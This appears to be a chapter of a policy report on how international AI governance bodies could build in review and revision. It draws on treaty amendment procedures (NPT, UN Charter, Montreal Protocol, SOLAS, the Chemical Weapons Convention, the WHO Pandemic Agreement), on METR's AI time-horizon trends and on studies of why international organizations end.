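A right to reopen an agreement does not mean that anyone will do the work of revising it. Governments have to analyze the problem, consult their ministries, win over their parliaments and call in political favors, and they waste this effort if other governments do not do the same. Michael Manulak (2022), in *Change in Global Environmental Politics*, argues that institutions therefore go unreformed, even when many members want change, until states expect others to make the effort at the same time. Manulak models this as a stag hunt, or assurance game.

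A conspicuous date, which Manulak calls a temporal focal point, can create that trust. An anniversary or a major conference helps because each government can see that the others have noticed the date too, even if it gives them no new information about the problem. In *What'll it take to Reform the United Nations*, Manulak reports that over fifty years, states concluded more than a third of global environmental conventions in just two periods of two years each. The first Rio Earth Summit, in 1992, led to conventions on climate change, biodiversity and desertification, and to a new UN commission. At the second, in 2012, governments transformed the UN Environment Programme and approved the process that produced the Sustainable Development Goals.

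The rival view is that international bodies change mainly after shocks. Colgan, Keohane and Van de Graaf (2012) studied international energy institutions and described long periods of stability broken by bursts of change, which they linked to powerful states' dissatisfaction with the existing bodies. In the best-known burst, oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency after the 1973 oil crisis. Manulak agrees that a shock can focus attention and resources, and claims only that a scheduled occasion can sometimes do the same.

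Manulak's evidence does not fully separate the two explanations. Treaties that cluster around summits might have come anyway, since governments can delay an almost finished treaty to sign it at a famous event. The evidence also covers only environmental policy, and focal points are easier to recognize after they have produced something. The argument still matters for AI, because waiting for a shock is a poor plan if the first serious one could be irreversible.

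Manulak's account of focal points also suggests a limit on how often a body should hold major reviews. Focal points are unique moments, and a review held every six months would soon become routine. A body could hold frequent technical reviews to correct thresholds and definitions, and save questions about its mandate and voting rules for a rarer, more prominent meeting.

### How often should a review take place?

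A simple formula shows how the cost of reviewing and the speed of change affect the best interval. It is an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose each review costs K and brings the rules fully up to date. The rules then start to age, so that after t years they cause losses at a rate of ct a year. Over an interval of T years, these losses add up to cT²/2. Adding the cost of one review and dividing by T gives the average cost per year:

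K/T + cT/2

The first term is large when the interval is short, and the second is large when it is long. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, at T = √(2K/c). With K = 4 and c = 2, the best interval is two years and the average cost is 4 a year. Reviewing every year or every four years would cost 5 a year, so a moderate error in choosing the interval does not matter much.

If the rules go out of date four times as fast, c rises to 8 and the best interval halves to one year. Keeping the two-year schedule would bring the average cost to 10 a year. Switching to yearly reviews would lower it to 8, still twice the original cost, so more frequent reviews only partly make up for faster change. Reducing the cost of each review helps more. If the body also cut that cost from 4 to 1, for instance by letting experts change a technical annex, the best interval would fall to six months and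 the average cost would return to 4.

The formula assumes that every review succeeds. If each one had only an even chance of producing a change, the best interval between reviews in the original example would fall from two years to about 14 months, because members would need more attempts. The formula also assumes that losses are gradual and recoverable, so it does not account for a single catastrophe.

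METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how fast AI changes. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that it completes half of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that time horizons on mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. An earlier METR report, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), gave slower rates. If each rate continued, the length of task would grow as follows:

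| Doubling time | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (all models, January 2026 estimate) | 3.6-fold | 48-fold | 630-fold |
| 131 days (models since 2023, January 2026 estimate) | 7-fold | 330-fold | 16,000-fold |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 100,000-fold |

At the latest rate, if a body reviewed its rules every five years, then by the time of each review it would be applying rules from when AI systems could manage only a hundred-thousandth of the current task length. But the figures in the five-year column are too uncertain to count as a forecast. The three rows differ by a factor of more than 150 after five years, although METR published all three estimates within a year. Small errors in the doubling time also compound. If the true doubling time were 10% longer than 3.6 months, the five-year figure would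 be about 36,000, and if it were 10% shorter, the figure would be about 375,000.

The measurements are also becoming less reliable. In March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explained that models could now do most of the tasks in its collection, which made the results more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. An independent reanalysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, so the trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. Extrapolated horizons also soon become too long for METR to check. Public models now reach up to 27 hours. A thousand times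 that is about 13 years of full-time work, and nobody can time people on tasks of that length.

Progress may also be uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes weaker results where success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. But growth could speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. In either case, the value of c has to come from the particular rule, because a tenfold increase in task length does not make a rule ten times more outdated. A ban on AI control of nuclear weapons might need no change at all, while a threshold based on computing power could fail within months.

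### Reviews triggered by events or measurements

If nobody can predict the pace of AI progress, a body could tie its reviews to that progress, for example by promising one whenever time horizons had grown tenfold. The review would come after about 21 months if time horizons doubled every 196 days, and after about 12 months if they doubled every 3.6 months. Calendar reviews would keep the same interval at either pace until the members agreed to change it.

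A body could also require a review after a specific event, such as a major accident or the first time an AI system passes a particular test of dangerous ability. Such a rule would channel the political will that follows a shock into a procedure with a deadline. Unlike an accident, a capability test can trigger the review before any harm occurs.

The difficulty is that somebody has to decide whether the trigger condition has been met. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's safety policy applies when AI progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic wrote in a filing to investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thought it already had.

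METR had just examined the same question from inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's central estimate was a doubling of the earlier rate of progress, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. That range extends well above and below the threshold. The public could not settle the question either, because Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Governments would probably disagree more sharply than these analysts did. A state that feared tighter rules could dispute the measurements or withhold its companies' results.

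This is Koremenos's noise problem again, but a body can reduce it by limiting what the trigger sets off. If crossing a threshold automatically tightened the rules, states would fight over the measurements. If it only required them to meet within sixty days, a false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary meeting, so they could accept a less certain signal. The body could also name in advance who decides whether the threshold has been crossed, so that no member can block the meeting.

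A calendar review happens without anyone having to prove anything first. Its date is also public years ahead, which gives governments time to prepare and may create the shared expectation that Manulak describes. A sensible clause would therefore set a latest date for the next review and let a trigger bring it forward. The review would then take place even if a signal was missed or disputed, and could happen sooner if change came faster than the founders expected.

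### Is one body or many easier to correct?

The same uncertainty affects how many bodies states should create. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) argued that a central organization could have more political weight and avoid duplicated work, but might be slow and brittle and struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership. They concluded that a well-designed central body could be beneficial, but that being locked into a bad one could be worse than fragmentation.

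The Brookings Institution's *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry and colleagues, 2025) argues that a distributed set of institutions, which can develop step by step, suits a fast-moving technology better than a single body. If one institution adopts a poor testing method, the others need not follow it, and governments can compare the results.

States with several bodies to choose from can also correct a failure by moving the subject to a different body. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of intellectual property, which seemed to belong to the World Intellectual Property Organization. The countries that produce most patents moved it to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and so got stronger enforcement without reforming the older body. Weaker states can seldom do this, and they may see such a move as an escape from rules they had relied on rather than a correction.

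Koremenos and colleagues also expect centralization to become more useful as the number of states grows, because a single organization replaces many separate negotiations and can collect information for everyone. It can also correct a shared rule in one decision. When rules are divided among many separate bodies, their members may not notice that two sets of rules now conflict.

Whether a single body or several would be easier to correct depends on how many of them need to get the answer right. Imagine five independent bodies, each with an even chance of correcting a certain mistake in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 97%, but the chance that all five do is only 3%. For a better method of testing models, one success may be enough, since the other bodies can copy it. For a limit on dangerous training runs, if even one body keeps the old rule, developers could move their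 training there. A single body with an even chance of reform would therefore be worse than the five at improving test methods, but much better at correcting the limit.

The calculation assumes that the bodies decide independently and the central body has the same chance of reform as each small one. The second assumption overstates the central body's chance if it works by consensus among nearly two hundred states. There is therefore a good case for distributing research, testing and advice among several institutions. The case for a single body is strongest for the few rules that must apply everywhere, and only if its founders give it a procedure for change that no single member can block.

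## How treaties provide for their own revision

Most treaties include a few articles on how their parties can change them. These articles specify who may propose a change, who decides on it and by what majority, which states it binds, and how soon. They also determine whether a single member can block reform, and treaties on weapons, ozone, shipping and health differ widely on this point.

### Review conferences

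Article VIII(3) of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose official text the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes, required the parties to hold a review conference five years after the treaty took effect. A majority of the parties can obtain further conferences at five-year intervals by requesting them. Each conference examines whether the parties are fulfilling the treaty's purposes and provisions, but the article gives it no power to change anything and sets no voting rule.

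The Biological Weapons Convention has a similar article, Article XII, quoted in Pearson's *The Fifth BTWC Review Conference*. It allowed a majority of the parties to bring the review conference forward and required the review to take new scientific and technological developments into account. This duty is useful for any treaty on a fast-moving technology, although the parties only have to consider the new science, not respond to it. The article requires only one conference, and the parties have agreed to the others as they went along, although UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* summarizes the article as providing for a review every five years.

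### Amendments that need ratification

If a review finds a fault in the Non-Proliferation Treaty's text, correcting it requires one of the hardest amendment procedures in use. Any party may propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can call a conference to consider it. A majority of all parties must then approve it, including every party with recognized nuclear weapons and every party on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Those states must all ratify it too. The Board has 35 members, so more than thirty states each have a veto. Even then, the amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

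The UN Charter gives fewer states a veto. Under Article 108, in *Chapter XVIII*, two-thirds of the General Assembly's members must vote for an amendment, and two-thirds of the UN's 193 members, or 129, must ratify it. The ratifying states must include the five permanent members of the Security Council, which are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. An amendment can therefore fail because one permanent member's legislature does not act, even if that country's diplomats voted for it.

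An amendment to the UN Charter binds every member once it takes effect, unlike an amendment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The General Assembly adopted one Charter amendment on 20 December 1965, and it entered into force for all members almost two and a half years later, on 12 June 1968 (United Nations, 1965). Algeria ratified it in April 1969, ten months after it had become binding on Algeria.

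Article 109 of the UN Charter allows a general conference to review the whole Charter. Two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine of the fifteen Security Council members can call one, so no single permanent member can block it. If no conference had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, the Charter required the Assembly to consider calling one at that session, with approval needed from only a simple majority of its members and any seven Council members. But changes recommended by a conference take effect only if all five permanent members ratify them.

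Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can veto an amendment by openly voting against it. According to *Article XV Amendments*, a majority of all parties must also vote in favor. Once every state that voted in favor has ratified the amendment, it binds all parties within thirty days. A state with mild doubts can abstain, and the others can go ahead without its ratification.

### Adjustments to the ozone limits

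The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits substances that damage the ozone layer, and its parties can tighten those limits without ratification. *Article 2*, on the UN Environment Programme's website, gives the original wording of the procedure. Under Article 2(9), the secretariat circulates a proposed adjustment at least six months before the parties meet. The parties must try to reach consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. The decision takes effect six months after official notice is sent, unless the parties choose another date. It binds every party, including those that voted against it.

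Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, the two-thirds majority needed to adopt an adjustment also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, which gave the largest consumers a strong position. The London Amendment, reproduced in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), replaced that consumption test with a double majority. An adjustment now needs the support of a majority of the developing countries with low consumption and a majority of all the other parties, so neither group can impose one on the other.

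Parties to the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* must base adjustments on expert assessments. Article 6 requires them to reassess the limits at least every four years and to convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment. The protocol connects review to reform more closely than the weapons treaties do, because the parties who receive the experts' findings can change the limits at their next meeting.

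An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol can change the figures only for substances already on the protocol's lists. Adding a new substance takes an amendment. Under Article 9 of the protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention (published by UNEP), an amendment normally takes effect only after two-thirds of the protocol's parties ratify it, and it binds only those that have ratified.

The parties used both procedures at their London meeting on 29 June 1990. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) entered into force on 7 March 1991, but the London Amendment did not do so until August 1992. The parties evidently expected the slower procedure to be a problem, because UNEP's *Decision II/16*, from the same meeting, recommended reviewing Article 9 to speed up amendments.

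### Tacit acceptance at sea

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets rules on matters such as ships' construction, fire protection and lifeboats. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect twelve months after two-thirds of the parties had accepted it, according to the text on the legal database i-law. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency responsible for the convention, reports in *Conventions* that governments adopted amendments in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect.

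Nobody could have learned this from the wording of the clause, which looked reasonable, because what a treaty allows its parties to do can be very different from what they manage to do. Once two-thirds of the parties had accepted an amendment, it would have bound even those that had said nothing, but those parties did not count toward the two-thirds.

IMO explains the delay partly by the number of acceptances required. Two-thirds of a large membership is often more states than it took to bring the treaty into force. The 1974 version of SOLAS, for example, needed 25 parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage to enter into force. By May 2016 it had 162 parties, according to the *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS Convention)* (1974), so a two-thirds requirement would have meant 108 acceptances.

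The 1974 version was itself a way around the blockage. Governments wrote a new convention that included all the stalled amendments, and it took effect on 25 May 1980, more than thirteen years after they had adopted the earliest ones. For most of the technical annex, they also introduced tacit acceptance, under which a change binds every party that does not object before a deadline. South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951) reprints the procedure, Article VIII:

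1. Any party proposes an amendment. IMO's Secretary-General circulates it at least six months before the Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
2. All parties may take part in the committee's decision. Two-thirds of those present and voting must approve the amendment, and at least a third of all parties must be present.
3. The amendment counts as accepted after two years, or after another period of at least one year that the committee has chosen. It fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.
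4. Six months later, the amendment binds every party that has not objected.

With 162 parties, at least 55 must object to stop an amendment. Under a rule requiring two-thirds to accept, 55 states could have stopped it by doing nothing, but now each must send a written objection.

IMO reports that amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months. The committee can allow longer, presumably to give shipowners time to prepare. For amendments from its ninety-sixth session, held in May 2016, it set an acceptance date of 1 July 2019 (UK government, 2020). They entered into force on 1 January 2020, about 43 months after the session, according to i-law.

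If a state objects to an amendment, other governments need not recognize its safety certificates on the matters the amendment covers, according to the text in Australia's *Navigation Act 1912* (2011). Its ships could then have trouble in foreign ports. A state that only needs more time can exempt itself for a year, or longer if the committee agrees, and its certificates stay valid. Changes to the structure of ships normally apply only to new ones. An AI treaty could similarly protect models that developers had already trained, but those might be the models the change was meant to regulate.

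The International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report and respond to the spread of disease, have a similar opt-out but not the collective veto. When the World Health Assembly amends them, the change binds every state that does not reject it or enter a reservation in time, no matter how many others object. In 2022 the Assembly shortened the timetable for future amendments, giving states ten months to object instead of eighteen. The changes now take effect after twelve months instead of twenty-four.

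### Technical changes to the chemical weapons rules

Opt-outs leave different states under different rules, which would be awkward for a treaty that relies on inspections. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this with a special procedure for changing its annexes. Article XV(4) applies the procedure to administrative and technical changes, and to every change to the lists of chemicals the convention controls.

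Under Article XV(5), any party may propose such a change. The Director-General of the organization that runs the convention has 60 days to evaluate it, and the Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, has 90 days from receiving it to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends approval and no party objects within another 90 days, the change passes. It takes effect for all parties 180 days after the Director-General announces the result, so the process can take about a year.

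If a party objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the conference of all parties, which seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority. One state's objection can therefore delay a proposal but not block it. A Council recommendation to reject a proposal isn't final either, because any party can object and have the conference decide. This may be a better model for AI than tacit acceptance, because uncontroversial changes pass without a meeting, disputed ones can go to a vote, and all parties end up with the same rules.

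The drafters excluded certain subjects from this procedure, including the rules for challenge inspections, in which one state demands a short-notice inspection of another. Changing those rules requires a full amendment, which a single negative vote can defeat. Whether a proposed change succeeds can therefore depend on whether it counts as "technical", and the conference settles disputes over that.

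### A fixed term

A fixed term forces the parties to make a decision even if nobody proposes a change. When the first term of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ran out, Article X(2) let the parties continue the treaty indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. They could not let it end, so the clause was weaker than a true sunset clause. The decision required a majority of all the parties but no ratification.

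Amending any article of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires the agreement of more than thirty specific states, but a simple majority of the parties was enough to extend the whole treaty indefinitely. The parties chose to do so in 1995, so they no longer have a future date at which a majority can reconsider how long the treaty should last.

### A recent combination

WHO's Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, combines several of these devices. Every five years, a conference of the parties must review how the agreement is functioning. Any party can also request an extraordinary session, which takes place if at least a third of the parties support the request within six months. An outbreak could therefore prompt an early meeting, but waiting up to six months for support would be a long delay in a pandemic.

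The parties must try to reach consensus on ordinary amendments, but as a last resort three-quarters of those voting can adopt the text. An amendment takes effect ninety days after two-thirds of the parties have accepted it, but only for those that have. The drafters based the two-thirds on the number of parties on the day of adoption, so states that join later do not raise the number of acceptances required.

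The conference can choose a faster procedure for procedural, scientific, technical or administrative annexes. Such an annex binds every party that does not refuse it within six months, however many others refuse. This is much quicker than the SOLAS procedure. However, the conference has to decide to use the faster procedure, so states that dislike a proposed annex can first argue about which procedure should apply.

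None of this takes effect until the agreement is in force, which requires sixty ratifications. States could not sign it until the Assembly had adopted a further annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits that come from them. The negotiators had secured agreement on the main text by leaving this subject until later.

### The same change by three routes

The invented treaty on training runs shows how much the choice of procedure matters. Suppose its 40 parties, 15 developed countries and 25 developing ones, want to lower the reporting threshold to a tenth of its current value. The proposal goes out on 1 January 2027, and all 40 parties attend the meeting on 1 July and vote.

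The table applies three existing sets of rules to this change: the Vienna Convention's rules for amending a protocol, the Montreal Protocol's rules for adjustments, and the SOLAS rules for tacit acceptance. It assumes that the ratified amendment receives its 27th ratification two years after the vote, a little faster than for the Charter amendment of 1965, and that official notices for the other two go out on the day of the vote.

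| Route | How many states can stop it | When it takes effect | Which states it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratified amendment | 14 by voting against it, or 14 by not ratifying | Late September 2029, with no guaranteed date | Those that have ratified, at first 27 |
| Adjustment | 8 developed or 13 developing countries by voting against it | 1 January 2028 | All 40 |
| Tacit acceptance | 14 by voting against it, or 14 by objecting later | 1 January 2029 at the earliest, 1 January 2030 by default | All that have not objected, at least 27 |

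The adjustment is the fastest because it requires no national decisions after the vote. It is also the easiest to vote down, since the double majority lets eight developed countries defeat it. On its default timetable, tacit acceptance brings a change into effect slightly later than the ratified amendment does. But the ratified amendment's date is only an assumption, and the SOLAS amendments of the 1960s never took effect. Under tacit acceptance, the parties know the effective date when they vote, and only active opposition can change the outcome.

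If 27 states ratify the amendment and 13 do not, developers could move training runs to the 13 that still have the old threshold. The same could happen under tacit acceptance if 13 states objected. Only the adjustment gives all 40 states the same threshold.

The table counts all states equally, but the 1987 ozone rule and the SOLAS objection rule also give weight to a state's share of the regulated activity. The obvious equivalent for AI is computing power. The United States has most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so it might be able to stop the change alone if the drafters copied either rule.

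Even an adjustment to one number takes a year, with six months' notice before the meeting and a six-month delay after the vote. In that time, AI time horizons would grow about tenfold at METR's latest rate. Drafters of an AI treaty could shorten both periods for urgent changes, but governments would have less time to study what they were agreeing to.

### The cost in national consent

Ratification is slow partly because it gives national parliaments a say. Under an adjustment clause, a parliament that agreed to reporting for a few enormous training runs might find the duty extended to many more companies without having voted on the change. Defenders can reply that the parliament accepted the clause with the rest of the treaty, and that the government still had a vote at the meeting. This reply is more convincing for small corrections than for a tenfold cut in the threshold. The drafters could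 limit each adjustment, for instance to a halving, but a tenfold cut would then take four adjustments.

Tacit acceptance preserves more consent, since any state can object. But a small government may miss the deadline for objecting or lack the staff to work out how an amendment would affect it. Its silence then counts as agreement, even if nobody there has considered the change.

Governments are sensitive about losing control in this way. The negotiators of WHO's Pandemic Agreement included an article denying the organization's secretariat any authority to direct national law or to impose lockdowns or vaccine mandates. If a treaty's revision procedure makes it easy for a majority to bind states against their will, some states might refuse to join, or accept only weak obligations at the start.

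The right to withdraw offers a state some protection against changes it opposes, but the withdrawal may take effect too late. Under both SOLAS and the Pandemic Agreement, a withdrawal normally takes effect a year after the state gives notice. If an AI treaty combined that notice period with adjustments that take effect in six months, a state that gave notice on the day it was outvoted would still have to follow the adjustment for about six months. A three-month notice period, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let the state leave before the adjustment took effect, but would also make it easier for any state to abandon the treaty.

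## Statistical studies of how international organizations change and end

The ship-safety amendments of the 1960s showed that a revision clause can look workable and still produce nothing. A few cases cannot show how common this is, so political scientists have built datasets of hundreds of treaties and organizations. They can use these datasets to count how often states write flexible agreements and how often organizations end, but it is much harder to tell whether flexibility makes an organization last longer or work better.

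### How often treaties include flexible terms

In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Koremenos studied a random sample of more than 200 agreements from the UN's treaty collection. The agreements cover economics, the environment, human rights and security, and some have only two parties.

Most agreements in the sample have a limited term. Koremenos reports in the first chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, that more than 80% of the economic agreements do, but only just over half of the environmental ones. A later chapter reports that 70% of all the agreements let a state withdraw and 19% have an escape clause. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, have none of these three features, so treaties that bind their parties permanently with no way out are rare.

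These headline figures do not include the share of agreements with review clauses. The figures for limited terms are a poor substitute, because an expiring term forces the parties to act, while a review only requires them to meet. The average agreement also creates no intergovernmental body, so the figures apply more to treaties than to standing organizations.

*Contracting around International Uncertainty* tests Koremenos's theory of limited terms on a random sample of agreements. It finds that states choose limited terms more often when the future is more uncertain. This supports the theory but also makes it difficult to measure the effects of limited terms.

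### How many organizations have ended

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compiled a record of 561 international organizations that governments founded between 1815 and 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist. Debre and Dijkstra (2020) take this figure as their starting point in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*.

The record covers only organizations with at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. Most of the AI bodies would not qualify. The G7 and the AI summits have no permanent secretariat, and the record leaves out bodies that other organizations created, such as the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue. WAICO should qualify once it starts work. Shanks, Jacobson and Kaplan found that between 1981 and 1992, organizations created by other organizations ended at a significantly higher rate than those that states founded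 directly, so the UN's AI bodies may be more likely to end than these figures suggest.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also recorded how organizations ended, and these categories account for 211 of the 218:

| How the organization ended | Number |
|---|---|
| A successor replaced it | 61 |
| Its members dissolved it | 58 |
| It lapsed, with more than ten years of inactivity | 48 |
| It merged with another organization or became part of one | 40 |
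| Its founding treaty expired | 4 |

Almost half of these organizations were replaced by another body or merged with one. The OECD, for example, replaced an earlier organization in 1961, with the same Paris headquarters and mostly the same members. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that states may replace an organization to get around members who would block its reform, but does not test this. Dijkstra (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, reports that 21 of 26 major organizations that ended passed on legal arrangements or assets to other institutions.

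Very few organizations ended because their treaty expired. But most founders set no end date, and members can renew a treaty that has one, so the small number does not show that sunset clauses are harmless.

International organizations are most likely to end when they are young. Those that ended had lasted 23 years on average. About 8% of the 561 organizations studied ended within ten years of their founding, and about 20% within twenty. The risk falls after the first three decades and levels off at around fifty years. This may be because older organizations have more expertise and more governments that depend on them, or because the weak ones ended early.

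International organizations also end more often in times of political upheaval. In the 1940s, 29% of existing organizations ended. The share was 5% in the 1980s and rose to 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War.

Organizations with more members lasted longer, perhaps because they had more money and staff, or because a crisis in one region left members elsewhere that still needed the organization. However, successful organizations also attract members, so a large membership may be partly a result of success. Of the global organizations, 28% ended, compared with 41% of regional ones.

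Technical and scientific organizations were among the least likely to end, and security organizations were the most likely. The result for security organizations is statistically significant only if organizations with a successor count as survivors. The implications for an AI body depend on its function. A panel that summarizes research resembles the technical organizations, but a body that limits the training of powerful models would deal with questions of national power, as security organizations do.

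### Organizations that exist but achieve little

An organization can keep its office and hold meetings long after it stops making progress. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, tried to count such cases among 70 economic organizations between 1948 and 2013. All aimed for free trade among their members, so she could measure their output the same way.

For each year, Gray compared trade among an organization's members with the amount a standard economic model predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a shared language. She counted the organization as alive if it met at least once that year and trade reached the predicted level. She called it a zombie if it was active but trade fell short. She counted it as dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations* did not list it or listed it as inactive.

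About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. These shares appear to count each organization once per year, so they can't be compared directly with the 39% that had ended by 2015.

A zombie organization can also recover. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade organization, went eighteen years without a full meeting before its members met again in 2012, and Gray reclassified it from zombie to alive. A researcher who recorded only whether organizations existed would have missed both its decline and its recovery.

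Trade is a rough measure of what an organization does, because members may trade more due to a different agreement or less due to a recession. An organization can also fail at its first task and succeed at another. The Economic Community of West African States achieved little in trade, but it turned to security in 1990 and built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system.

Gray found that organizations were more likely to be alive if their staff could act independently and their headquarters were in a city where people wanted to work. She measured a city's appeal by the hardship allowance that the US State Department pays its employees there. The Caribbean Community, for example, struggled to fill senior posts in Georgetown, Guyana, as conditions in the city worsened. The link with location could also arise because governments put bodies they care little about in unattractive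 cities, though Gray doubts that they would bother to create an organization they expected to fail. Recruitment could be even harder for an AI body, which would compete with AI companies for many of the same people.

In a policy brief for the United Nations University (2026), Gray proposed four categories: life, stagnation, change, and decline or death. The new method compares an organization's meetings and activities with its own past record, so it can be used outside trade and can classify bodies that take up new work. It is less useful for the UN Panel, which published its first report only in 2026 and has almost no record to compare against.

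### Design and survival

Debre and Dijkstra tested whether flexible rules help organizations survive. They studied 150 organizations from a dataset of 534, choosing most at random within categories of subject and region and adding a few prominent ones. By 2014, 89 still existed, 36 had ended, 16 had been replaced by a successor and 9 had merged with another organization.

They expected four features to help: a right to withdraw or make reservations, a loosely worded mandate, an amendment or sunset clause, and majority voting. None of the first three had a statistically significant effect.

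This result is weaker than it sounds because the estimate is imprecise. The coefficients imply that an organization with an amendment or sunset clause had about a fifth less risk of ending in a given year than one without. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about a quarter of the risk without such a clause to more than two and a half times that risk, so the clauses could have been very helpful or quite harmful. About three-quarters of the founding treaties had clauses on amendment and withdrawal, which left few without them for comparison.

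Debre and Dijkstra also group amendment procedures and sunset clauses together, although the two have opposite results if members do nothing. They did not measure review clauses separately.

The number of staff mattered much more. In the fullest version of their model, an organization with more than 50 permanent staff was about a tenth as likely to die in a given year as a smaller one. Debre and Dijkstra suggest that officials help an organization survive by helping members reach compromises, finding new tasks in a crisis and defending their own jobs. For instance, when the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency kept going by persuading other states to give more.

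This effect may be smaller than it appears, for two reasons. Powerful states may give large staffs to the organizations they already intend to keep. Also, exact staff numbers existed for only 100 of the 150 organizations, and most of the other 50 had ended. Debre and Dijkstra usually coded an organization without exact numbers as small unless the literature suggested a large staff. Some large organizations that left few records may therefore have been miscoded as small, which would exaggerate the benefit of size.

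Only four large organizations in the sample ceased to exist. Three, including the League of Nations, ended after major political upheavals. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, is the closest parallel to an international AI body. Its members dissolved it because its field was changing rapidly and UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, was competing with it. A large staff may protect an organization better against hostile governments than against changes in its field.

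Organizations were more likely to be replaced when their members' preferences diverged and their institutions were weak. An AI body with weak institutions and members who disagree might therefore be more likely to be replaced than thoroughly reformed.

The studies reach different conclusions about outside pressure. In *What Kills International Organizations?*, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni identifies external shocks as a leading cause of death, whereas Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect from wars between members or declining economies. They also found none from the number of members. With only 36 deaths in their sample, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Shocks and staff size may also interact, since a war or crisis could put many organizations at risk and a large staff could help some of them survive.

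### Majority voting

Majority voting was a partial exception among the flexible rules that Debre and Dijkstra studied. Organizations that used it at first had a higher risk of dying than those that worked by consensus, but the study's coefficients imply that their risk became lower after about 12 or 13 years. Of the 60 organizations with majority voting, 12 died, at an average age of about 15. Perhaps outvoted members lose interest early on, while organizations that survive this period can avoid deadlock later, but 12 deaths are limited evidence for this.

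Sommerer, Squatrito, Tallberg and Lundgren studied the policy output of 30 organizations rather than how long they lasted. They measured its yearly growth between 1980 and 2011 and found that majority voting had an independent positive effect. Giving more authority to independent officials raised output when outside groups, such as companies and campaigners, also had more access. More output is not necessarily better, since a body could pass many decisions without updating the one rule that mattered. Still, the finding on majority voting supports the view that consensus slows organizations down.

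Gould (2016), in *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, coded the voting rules of 219 organizations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in the use of consensus. Founders of an AI body who wanted majority voting would be going against this trend.

### Withdrawals and the events of 2026

States that cannot change an organization can leave or threaten to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counted 488 exits since 1914 and found that states often use withdrawal to seek changes. According to Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization*, 387 of the exits up to 2022 were withdrawals and 101 were suspensions. The withdrawals affected only 17% of organizations and have not become more frequent over the past 10 to 15 years.

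*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* reports that an organization is more likely to end when a larger share of its members leave. However, the departure of a region's dominant state is associated with survival, and many such states return, often after reforms. Dominant states may be more willing to leave organizations that are strong enough to survive without them, so the association does not show that their departure helps.

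In January 2026 the United States announced its withdrawal from 66 international organizations (Kauffmann 2026, *The United States' withdrawal from international organizations*). That is equal to about a sixth of all withdrawals recorded between 1914 and 2022, although some of the 66 may not meet the definition of an organization used in the dataset of those withdrawals. The studies of death and dormancy use data that end between 2013 and 2016, so their reassuring results for large organizations come from a period when the United States was less hostile to them.

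### Why the effect of a review clause is hard to measure

None of these studies isolates the effect of a review clause. Comparing agreements with and without one could be misleading, because states choose flexible terms more often for unstable problems, and agreements on those problems would fail more often under any rules.

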